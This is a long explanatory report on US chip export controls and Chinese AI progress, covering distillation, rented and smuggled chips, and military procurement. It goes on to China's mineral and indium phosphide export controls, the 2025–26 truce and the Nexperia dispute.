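One explanation is that Chinese developers get more out of each chip. DeepSeek invented a way to compress the data a model keeps in memory while it writes. It reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, at a cost of about $6 million. Those figures cover only the final training run, not earlier experiments, but V3 was still very cheap for its quality. The Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT) says in its *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) that export restrictions pushed Chinese developers to concentrate on efficiency.

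This better explains why Chinese models are cheap than why they are close behind American ones. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them too, on 16 times as many chips. Finding new methods also takes many experiments, which need chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that such discoveries leak quickly between the two countries, and that if either is ahead in making them, it is probably the United States. A follower still gains from leaks, because it can copy a successful method without repeating the failed experiments.

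#### Training on American models

Another way to follow American companies is distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers (Toner, 2026). American companies now use more than half of their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem repeatedly and learns from the attempts that work. A rival can skip most of the failed attempts by training its own model to imitate the finished solutions. In a DeepSeek experiment, a small model trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Both models were Chinese, so the experiment shows that distillation works but not how much Chinese AI has gained from American models.

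Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them, and its requests concentrated on software engineering. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding, which fits the theory that they improve by training on American models' output.

Moonshot has denied that distillation was responsible for the improvement in its Kimi K3 model, which it attributes to changes in the model's design. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI lab from distilling competitors' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese news outlet paraphrased Zhang as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

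The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation gains China about 6.5 months. By the relation above, that is as much as China would gain from four times as many chips. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. But there are few experiments to base such an estimate on. The institute's figure also accounts for the whole difference between the expected lead and the actual one. That leaves nothing to be explained by leaked methods, which probably matter too, or by training data that Chinese companies buy cheaply a few months after American companies do. The estimate is best treated as a rough, order-of-magnitude figure.

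It may soon be tested. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try harder to detect mass collection, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests the amount of data harvested has fallen by 90 to 99%. But Chinese companies can still buy access through resellers, and a coding model's actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

#### American chips

Chinese companies also train on American chips despite the controls. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, reports that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the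 finished model.

DeepSeek also relied on American chips, though it is often cited as proof that the controls don't matter. Its parent company owned more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023.

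This access explains why the 16-fold ratio isn't higher, but it can't explain the missing six months, because the ratio already includes rented chips. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025) estimated that if no American chips were sold or smuggled to China, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. A lasting advantage of that size would imply a lead of 14 to 18 months, though the estimate compares countries rather than companies.

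### Delays at Chinese companies

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that chip shortages would slow training of the company's Hunyuan models and delay updates. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on its own T-Head chips, according to Hindustan Times.

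The more dramatic reports come from anonymous sources. Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, expected that month, was behind schedule. One source said the new US rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites another source, who said Moonshot's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

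The November rule probably isn't the main reason GLM-5.5 missed its original date. Most of the training for a model due in November would have happened before then, and data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February to get a licence. Some may have stopped serving them early, since data centres in the region now have spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The crackdown on distillation could also have contributed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the crackdown affects the later stages of training, and so the updates between major models, while the limits on renting will hurt the huge early training runs that major new models need.

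If China lost all its rented chips, it would have 22% less computing power, which by the same relation would set it back only about a month. The effect would vary widely between companies. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin. The rented chips are also among the best that Chinese companies have, and a company can't easily replace a large linked cluster with chips scattered around China.

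Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, and they get priority for the best Chinese ones. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot have neither advantage. They lose money and have to keep releasing better models to raise more. An analyst at Morningstar told Hindustan Times that for them "stalling out is an existential risk."

Tom's Hardware suggests the gap between Chinese and American models could widen to nine months. The current leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Part of the difference comes from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse.

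### Military use

The Chinese military can still get American chips. The data company WireScreen analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and found 374 companies involved in this trade, some of them shell companies. Many of the records openly named restricted Nvidia chips. Costello (2026), who wrote up the results, concluded that export controls had caused friction and shortages but had not cut off the supply.

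The orders tend to be small. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, lists contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 for at least 56 restricted chips. The contracts were worth $1.7 million in total, and 56 chips would fill seven ordinary servers. One state research institute awarded a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University, which has also supplied a ship design institute, sought two A800s and ten gaming cards for remote control of a container terminal.

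Such records don't measure the military's total stock. C4ADS (2026) counted only chips named in available documents from a six-month period, and says the real number is almost certainly higher. But some of the records overstate the problem. A chip requested in a tender may never have arrived, and a supplier in China may have bought an A100 legally before October 2022. Several of the buyers are also civilian institutions with only indirect links to the military.

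The small orders still matter because many military uses need only a few chips. Running a small model takes far less hardware than training a frontier one. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 32 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits per parameter, so a single 80-gigabyte A100 can run one that sorts reports or answers questions about equipment. The military can also use a large model to produce examples for training a small one to do a particular job. Reuters found signs of this in a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*.

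Export controls have little chance of keeping a few dozen chips out of a country that has imported millions, but they can do more to slow the companies that train the models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* examines procurement documents that show the Chinese military adopting commercial models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, many of them trained on American-designed chips. If the controls hold these companies back, the military gets worse models. The United States therefore can't pursue its military aim without slowing Chinese AI as a whole. Licence conditions that exclude military users don't prevent most of the military's benefit from the chips, because it comes through commercial models.

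### Have the controls worked?

Supporters of the controls point first to the hardware gap. David Feith, a former US official, told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027 (Feith). The American share of the world's new AI computing power was 60 to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 and rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI data reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Supporters also argue that enforcement works where governments try it. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require permits for exports of American AI chips.

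Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the narrow gap in model quality to Chinese talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies that the controls hold back, so it isn't neutral, but Heim reached a similar view in 2025. He listed failures including the H800, the TSMC dies that reached Huawei and the memory that Chinese companies stockpiled, but still thought the controls had slowed China substantially.

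Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that the controls have failed. He has called China "nanoseconds behind" and says the restrictions cost Nvidia its Chinese market. "Nanoseconds" exaggerates how close China is, more so in chips than in model quality. A more serious version of the argument is that the controls have encouraged China's own development. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that they coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and that scarcity probably led to many of the efficient methods that Chinese developers now share with the world. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about twice its share two years earlier, according to the Chinese broker Everbright Securities. If the chip shortage is one reason Chinese companies give their models away, the controls have also helped those models find users abroad, including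 in the United States.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI rather than semiconductors, so the test is whether they widen the gap in computing power. Even with Huawei's larger share, the controls would pass that test, at least for some years, if Chinese chipmakers supplied less computing power than China could have imported. The critics have a better case over the longer term, because Huawei's engineers learn by making the chips that replace Nvidia's.

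#### What American suppliers have lost

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls had lost about $130 billion in combined stock market value. Their profits, borrowing from banks and employment also fell. These suppliers dropped Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover as well, and the economists found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with others at home or in allied countries. The study covered many kinds of technology, mostly in the period before the AI boom.

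The AI boom has made lost sales in China easier to bear, since American buyers such as Amazon are also short of computing power. US controls aren't the only reason for the lost sales. According to AI Central, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China, months after Washington had allowed them, because Beijing was blocking imports. American chipmakers may lose more later if Chinese chipmakers use their home market to become competitors elsewhere.

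#### What would have happened without them

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because no one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if China had been free to buy chips. The computing power used to train the top Chinese language models grew about threefold a year from late 2021, compared with fivefold in the rest of the world, according to The Independent's *China rapidly closing gap in race to human-level AI, report says* (2025). The slower growth could reflect the controls, but the period begins almost a year before the first of them.

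Lower spending is the main alternative explanation for why Chinese companies trail American ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spend about a quarter as much on chips as American companies. If the controls disappeared and Chinese spending stayed the same, Chinese companies could buy 1.6 times as much computing power. Based on how computing power translates into time, that would bring them only about two months closer to American companies.

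The Institute for Progress reached a very different answer in December 2025. It estimated that unlimited H200 sales would cut the American advantage in computing power made in 2026 to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. If it lasted, a 6.7-fold advantage would amount to a lead of about nine months, and a 1.2-fold advantage to less than one month. The institute assumed that Chinese companies would spend far more if they could buy good chips, with up to $15 billion from their government.

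The estimates therefore differ mostly over how much China would buy. Chinese developers are short of capital as well as chips, as Chan told Congress in April, which makes the smaller effect more likely. But their orders for Nvidia's chips and the prices they pay on the grey market suggest that they would spend much more if both governments let them. The effect on model quality is probably a few months, and the effect on how many people and companies Chinese developers can serve is probably larger.

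The coming year should provide better evidence. But American companies cut back distillation only a few months before Washington restricted renting, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. Chan suggests watching how well Chinese models perform when developers train them entirely on Chinese chips.

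## China's export controls on materials and the 2025 truce

China's government has answered the US chip controls mainly by restricting minerals, under a licensing system that now resembles the American one. Its restrictions in 2010 were much cruder. After a Chinese fishing boat and a Japanese coast guard ship collided near disputed islands, China stopped selling Japan rare earths, a group of 17 metals important for magnets and electronics, without announcing a ban. Smuggling weakened China's control over its exports, and the World Trade Organization later ruled against its export quotas. According to *Chained to China*, by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, Beijing then cut the number of rare earth producers from more than 100 to six, which made the industry easier to control. In 2020 it combined its export rules into one law.

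### How slow licensing restricts supply

Suppose a German factory needs dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets withstand heat and is on China's export control list. The German company can't apply for a licence itself, so its Chinese supplier applies to China's commerce ministry, enclosing the contract, a technical description and a certificate stating who will use the metal and for what. The German company has to supply much of this information and promise to use the dysprosium only for the declared purpose, according to Mondaq. Incomplete or inconsistent documents are among the most common causes of delay, according to a law firm's briefing by Zhou (2026).

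The ministry has up to 45 working days to decide but often takes longer, according to the Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *Understanding China's Export Control Law*. If the application raises national security concerns, it goes to the State Council, China's cabinet, which has no time limit. An ordinary licence covers a single export to a single user, so the factory must apply again for its next order.

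Forty-five working days is nine weeks, so a factory with six weeks of stock would have to stop for three weeks even if the ministry approved its application on the deadline. Officials can therefore cause a shortage while approving every application, and can ease or worsen it without changing the rules.

The USCC cites an estimate that China approved only about 25% of rare earth licence applications between April and June 2025, and Ford temporarily shut a plant in Chicago because of the shortage. Table.Media's *Survey* (2025) reports that the EU Chamber of Commerce in China had counted 19 approvals out of 141 applications by September. The chamber was hearing from members in difficulty, so the true approval rate for Europe may have been higher. In April 2026 the European Chamber (2026) reported that a licence could still take several months and that the process had improved only marginally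 in a year.

Chinese officials say they promptly approve exports for civilian use, China Daily reports. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the ministry decides which applications are complete. According to Eunews' *US-China truce* (2026), European companies complain that the ministry asks for different information when they reapply and doesn't make clear why some applications fail.

The USCC points out that Beijing can also use the paperwork to map foreign supply chains and find other products whose restriction would hurt. In a European survey reported by Daily Sabah, 11% of companies worried about having to reveal sensitive intellectual property.

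### Gallium, germanium and antimony

An Nvidia accelerator is mostly silicon, and China's best-known mineral controls cover materials used in other chips or in small amounts. Gallium is the main example. Manufacturers combine it with arsenic to make radio chips and with nitrogen to make efficient power-conversion chips, including those in server power supplies. China accounted for 99% of the world's gallium supply in 2024, according to US Geological Survey figures in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. An EU report cited by Mining Technology puts China's share at 94%. Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite for aluminium, so other countries have the raw material, but they have few plants that extract gallium from it.

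Germanium goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses, and chipmakers add thin layers of it to silicon to make some transistors faster. Antimony is used mainly in flame retardants, for example in the plastics around electronics, though some specialised semiconductors contain it. China is the largest producer of refined germanium and mined antimony, usually accounting for about 60% of world output of each.

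China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, in response to the US chip controls of October 2022. The rule covered eight gallium and six germanium products, according to Project Blue's *The impacts of suspending the ban on Ga–Ge–Sb exports to the USA* (2025). China added antimony in September 2024. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of all three materials to the United States.

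The ban made little difference to direct shipments of gallium and germanium to the United States. Chinese customs had already recorded none in the first ten months of 2024, when exporters only needed a licence. Prices outside China rose sharply. In Europe, the price of antimony trioxide, the form of antimony used in flame retardants, more than tripled during 2024.

American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico jumped in the months after the ban began, which suggests that Chinese antimony was still arriving through other countries. Beijing has tried to prevent this by claiming authority over Chinese minerals that foreign companies resell or build into their products, and by warning South Korean manufacturers of batteries and transformers that they could face sanctions. In June 2026 the commerce ministry also encouraged people to report violations involving strategic minerals,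 according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities* (2026).

### Rare earths

Rare earths matter more for the machines that make chips than for the chips themselves. Strong rare earth magnets drive the stage that positions the wafer in a lithography machine. A yttrium oxide coating protects the inner walls of etching machines from the plasma that cuts patterns into the wafer. A shortage would therefore hurt toolmakers first, and chipmakers later, when worn parts need replacing.

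China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes about 90% of the world's permanent magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of the 17 rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covers their alloys and compounds, and magnets that contain them.

Yttrium oxide cost more than 40 times as much in Europe in November 2025 as it had in January, while the price in China changed little. That gap suggests blocked trade, since a shortage of the metal would have raised prices in China too. Some shipments have since fallen further. Japan's imports of raw dysprosium dropped 82% in the first half of 2026, according to a headline linked from Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026).

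### How the dispute escalated in 2025

In February 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for tungsten, bismuth and several other metals. The controls covered indium products such as indium phosphide, which is used in optical transceivers. China added controls on rare earths in April, after Trump's much larger "reciprocal" tariffs. By July the two sides had traded access to US chip design software for access to Chinese magnets, and the dispute seemed to be easing.

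At the end of September, BIS published a rule known as the affiliates rule. Until then, Entity List restrictions applied to a listed company's subsidiary only if BIS had listed it too. Under the new rule, they would also apply to any foreign company in which listed companies owned at least 50%, directly or through other firms. BIS would add together the stakes of different listed companies, so the rule would cover a supplier owned 30% by one and 20% by another, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026). A listed company that owned only 40% would not trigger the rule, even if it controlled the board.

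The rule closed an obvious loophole, but it also restricted a very large number of companies that weren't on any list. American exporters would have to find out who owned their customers. If they couldn't, they might need a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

China responded on 9 October by adding five more rare earths to its control list, bringing the total to 12 of the 17. It also added equipment for refining rare earths and some battery technology. It would review exports of rare earths for advanced chips case by case. China also claimed authority over some goods made entirely abroad. For example, a German magnet maker would need Beijing's permission to sell a magnet to an American customer if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of the magnet's value. This requirement copied the principle of the US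 foreign direct product rule. Finished components were usually exempt if the rare earths in them could not be separated out, according to Mondaq.

Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Neither side let its measures take full effect. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. China suspended its October controls for a year and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026. BIS suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026.

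The White House said that under the deal China had promised to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed mineral controls, according to The Standard's *US business group says some critical minerals are 'nearly unobtainable' from China* (2026). But China's notices suspended only the October measures and the US-specific restrictions. American buyers still needed licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and the seven rare earths restricted in April, and China still banned dual-use exports to the US military.

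China issued some general licences, which cover repeated shipments. But these typically last a year, are based on the buyer's past purchases and have strict quarterly limits, according to the US-China Business Council's *Member Survey 2026* (Sullivan, 2026). A factory can keep running on such a licence but can hardly build a stockpile. In June 2026, American companies still had great difficulty getting yttrium and samarium-cobalt magnets.

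### What happened in November 2026

The truce didn't expire on schedule. On 23 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a two-month extension, and on 9 November both governments formally extended their suspensions. China renewed the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban separately, on 24 November, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). This was the position in early December:

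| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| China's October 2025 controls | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US affiliates rule | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's licensing of those three materials and seven rare earths | in force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to the US military | in force |

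BIS extended the suspension of the affiliates rule but did not soften the rule itself. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule will take effect in January unless the agency acts again.

China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the US rule on renting chips abroad, but five days after the rule took effect, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban. Beijing apparently valued the truce more than retaliating immediately. The next day, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China. China reserved the right to respond, and negotiations on a longer truce continue. Xi was expected to meet Trump again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

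### Nexperia

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how the same conflict can stop factories in Europe without a mineral shortage. It makes simple, cheap chips that switch and regulate current in cars and household electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia, once part of Philips, in 2018. The US government put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, so the affiliates rule would have restricted Nexperia too.

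At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government used a Cold War-era law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing serious management failings and a risk that technology and production would leave Europe. In October, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) reports that Zhang's lawyer later disclosed that Nexperia had considered selling its European factories, without telling other executives, to reduce the risk of US blacklisting.

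China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. Before the dispute, about 70% of the company's shipments came from there, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The plant packaged and tested chips, including ones from wafers made in Europe, so the European factories couldn't replace it. Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz urgently sought other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Carmakers have to test and approve even a cheap replacement chip before using it.

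Beijing lifted the block after the Busan summit, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025. But the court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. The Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese unit found its own wafer supply. Nexperia is now adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for new investors, with fines of up to €300 million if it does, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. Nexperia is also suing Wingtech for damages, which Wingtech puts at $2 billion, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

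China's export block worked quickly, since the Dutch government retreated within about two months of intervening. But it also gave carmakers a strong reason to find suppliers with no plant in China.

### How strong is China's leverage?

China could do serious damage within months by restricting exports. American defence suppliers hold less than a year's supply of critical minerals, and sometimes only a few months' worth, according to the USCC. Chipmakers need smaller amounts, so they should find it easier to keep a reserve, but in 2025 China reportedly warned foreign companies that it might cut them off if they stockpiled rare earths.

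Substitutes are also slow to arrive. Researchers have proposed iron nitride magnets, which contain no rare earths, but nobody makes them at close to the necessary scale. Recycling works in the laboratory but is far from commercial scale.

New mines take an average of 16.5 years from discovery to production. Adding refineries to existing mines is faster but still slow. MP Materials, which runs a rare earth mine in California, sent 98% of its output to China in 2019 and could refine only about half its output in the United States in 2025. That year the Pentagon invested $400 million in the company and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. At the August 2025 Chinese price of $88, the guarantee would cost the government $22 million for every 1,000 tonnes. These two metals are the main ingredients of most rare earth magnets, but neither is among the seven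 rare earths that China put under export controls in April 2025, so the guarantee does little to replace Chinese supplies of dysprosium or yttrium.

Chinese gallium should be easier to replace, because an aluminium refinery can add extraction equipment without a new mine. But keeping such a plant in business is difficult, because Chinese producers can cut prices once it opens, and private investors know this. When cobalt prices fell from $40 to $15 a pound between 2022 and 2023, largely because of Chinese competition, the only American cobalt mine closed. Japan has made progress by spending heavily on alternatives since 2010, but it took about 15 years to reduce China's share of its rare earth supply from over 90% to about 60%.

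China loses little in sales by using this leverage, because the markets for metals like gallium are small. It loses more when customers switch to other suppliers. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 29% of 38 affected companies were already shifting to suppliers outside China, and another 47% were looking but had found no workable alternative. About a third of European firms in another survey planned to move their sourcing, according to Bloomberg's *Europeans Tally Huge Costs of China’s Controls on Critical Goods* (2025). Sean Stein, the council's president, still expected American supply problems to last at least three years.

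China's controls have been better at stopping new US measures than at removing old ones. They helped persuade Washington to suspend the affiliates rule and lift its restrictions on chip design software. But during the truce Washington kept its bans on EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China, and restricted Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. China could press harder by enforcing the October rules, but Washington could then cut off design software again, along with parts for the American machines in Chinese chip factories. The factories would probably have as much trouble replacing those parts as Western companies have replacing yttrium.

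## Optical components: lasers, transceivers and the materials behind them

China put indium phosphide (InP) under export licensing in February 2025. This material affects AI data centres more directly than gallium or the rare earths do, because most of the lasers that connect racks of accelerators contain it. Chinese companies also assemble most of the finished optical parts for American data centres, using American chips and lasers, and the US government is considering whether to bar new models of those parts.

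### Why clusters need light

Accelerators that train a model together exchange data many times a second. Inside a rack, they do this over copper, which is cheap and uses almost no power. But copper blurs fast signals because each pulse spreads out as it travels and overlaps the next. Quinn, an analyst at ChinaTalk, compares this to talking quickly in an echoing room, where speaking louder doesn't help.

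The newest links carry 200 gigabits a second on each lane, or channel. Each pulse represents two bits, so a lane sends about 100 billion pulses a second, and a pulse lasts

1 ÷ 100 billion = 10 trillionths of a second

The signal moves about two millimetres along the wire in that time, so a one-metre cable holds some 500 pulses at once. At this data rate, ordinary copper cable becomes impractical beyond a metre or two, according to Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity*. Copper can therefore connect equipment within a rack, but not racks across a data hall.

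Light in a glass fibre blurs far less than an electrical signal in copper, but converting a signal to light and back takes power. An optical module uses roughly a hundred times as much power as a one-metre copper cable. Engineers therefore follow a rule that Quinn quotes from the chief executive of Arista, an American maker of network switches: "copper if you can, optics if you must".

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 600,000 modules (3 × 2 × 100,000) if it had three layers of switches, one optical link per accelerator at each layer and a module at both ends of every link. Some data centres need millions, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026).

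### Inside a transceiver

An optical transceiver is a metal module about ten centimetres long that plugs into the front of a switch or server. The current standard, 800G, usually has eight lanes of 100 gigabits a second, and its successor, 1.6T, has eight lanes of 200.

The electrical signal from the switch chip gets distorted as it crosses the circuit board to the module. A digital signal processor (DSP) cleans it up, using about half of the module's power. A laser produces steady light, and a modulator varies its brightness to match the signal. Lenses guide the light into the fibre, while an isolator keeps reflections from disturbing the laser. In the module at the other end, a photodetector turns the light into a faint current, an amplifier strengthens it and another DSP recovers the bits. A small controller adjusts the laser and reports to the switch.

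Most parts of an optical transceiver can be made from silicon, but the laser can't, because silicon gives off energy mainly as heat. Indium phosphide (InP) emits light efficiently at the wavelengths that travel best through fibre. Laser makers grow very thin crystal layers on an InP wafer, and they can't substitute a cheaper wafer because its atomic spacing has to match that of the layers. A common design, the electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), puts the laser and the modulator on one InP chip, and each data lane needs its own chip.

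### Who leads each layer

| Layer | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Finished modules | Innolight, Coherent, Eoptolink | about 60% of revenue |
| Lasers | Lumentum, Coherent, Mitsubishi Electric | 16% of capacity in 2025 |
| Signal processors | Broadcom, Marvell | buys American ones |
| InP wafers | Sumitomo Electric, AXT, JX | AXT makes most of its wafers in China |
| Indium | Chinese refiners | 70% of output |

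Chinese companies are strongest in assembling modules. Innolight has 27% of the revenue from data-centre transceivers, and Eoptolink, also Chinese, is third. The American companies Coherent and Lumentum have 17% and about 6%, respectively. American companies gave up much of this market to cheaper Chinese competitors and concentrated on optics for longer distances, according to Electronics360.

Lasers are harder to make, and American and Japanese companies lead. China's share of production capacity for the main types should rise from 16% in 2025 to almost 28% in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*.

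Sumitomo Electric of Japan and California-based AXT make almost 80% of the world's InP wafers, and JX Advanced Metals of Japan makes about another 10%. AXT produces most of its wafers in China through a subsidiary, Tongmei, and exporting those wafers requires Chinese licences.

China's 70% share of indium probably matters less than AXT's factory, though it looks like the strongest position in the table. A project by the Chinese company Guangdong Xiandao is meant to produce 40 tonnes of InP crystal a year. Indium makes up 79% of InP's weight, so the project would need about 32 of the roughly 1,000 tonnes of indium the world refines each year. Most indium goes into screens. South Korea and Japan refine it too, and laser makers could outbid screen makers for the small amount they need. Growing large InP crystals with few defects is a much rarer skill than refining indium.

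One module can depend on companies in both countries at several stages. Tongmei might grow the wafer in Beijing, Coherent might make the laser on it in Texas, and Innolight might then combine the laser with a Broadcom processor and sell the module to an American cloud company. Innolight and Eoptolink reportedly supply most of the 800G modules in Nvidia's clusters. Counterpoint Research found that the leading Chinese module makers earn more than 90% of their 800G and 1.6T revenue abroad, mainly from big American cloud companies.

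Washington could cripple Innolight by cutting off Broadcom's and Marvell's signal processors, but American data centres would lose Innolight's modules. Beijing has a somewhat better option in restricting supplies of indium phosphide (InP), because a wafer shortage would hurt foreign laser makers first. It would still hurt Innolight, which buys their lasers.

### China's licences for indium phosphide

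*The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026) reports that China's February 2025 rule covers InP and two indium compounds used to grow the laser layers, as well as related production technology. Exporters apply for each shipment under the same slow licensing process that China uses for rare earths. The official limit for a decision is about nine weeks. AXT's subsidiary received its first permits in late June 2025, almost five months after the controls began.

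AXT's InP revenue was only $3.6 million in the second quarter of 2025, when it had no export permits for most of that time, and recovered to $13.1 million in the next quarter. But the permits came irregularly. China cleared about 8,000 wafers in August 2025 and then only about 4,000 in late May 2026, according to *China's InP export trickle leaves the AI optics bottleneck intact*, from the technology blog Borecraft. Those numbers are hard to check and may not include every permit. If they are roughly right, the May batch was tiny compared with the 450,000 wafers a year that Yunnan Germanium, one of several Chinese competitors, is expanding to produce, though wafer sizes vary.

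A six-inch wafer cost about $1,400 before the controls and $5,000 by June 2026. Wafer shortages do much more harm than the higher price. If one wafer yields 5,000 working lasers (an illustrative number), its contribution to the cost of each laser has risen from 28 cents to a dollar. That adds less than $6 to the cost of a module with eight lasers, which sells for hundreds of dollars.

In early May 2026 Coherent warned investors of an InP shortage. About a week later its chief executive, Jim Anderson, joined the business delegation on President Trump's trip to China, partly to raise the delays in export licences, according to Reuters' *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*. American and Chinese trade negotiators had also discussed the delays in Seoul before the trip. *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han,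 2026) reports that China began approving the new batch later that month, but that suppliers expected only limited relief. Two Taiwanese companies, VPEC and LandMark, also had supply disruptions. Sumitomo, which makes its own wafers, told Reuters that the controls had not affected its production.

InP would be in short supply even if Beijing approved every licence application at once, because demand has grown faster than anyone can build crystal furnaces. AXT can sell inside China without a licence, yet it is rationing its customers there too, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*. By contrast, when China restricted yttrium, the price rose enormously in Europe and hardly changed in China, which suggested that blocked trade was the cause.

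But the licences affect who gets the scarce wafers. A Chinese laser maker can take delivery as soon as AXT finishes an order, while a foreign one may wait months for a permit. In the second quarter of 2026, AXT's sales to Chinese laser makers more than doubled from the previous quarter, and China provided over half of its total revenue, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*. Whether or not Beijing intended it, the controls help Chinese companies catch up in lasers, the part of the module where they are weak.

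AXT's InP revenue reached a record $54.3 million in the third quarter, and its order backlog grew from over $100 million to more than $500 million. It expects total revenue of about $90 million in the fourth quarter, counting only goods that already have permits or don't need them, according to Mukherjee in *Should You Buy, Sell or Hold AXTI Stock*. Exports are therefore continuing, but permits still limit them. The truce has not changed that, because the ban China suspended under it never covered InP, which still needs a permit. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* does not list InP among the materials in the latest extension.

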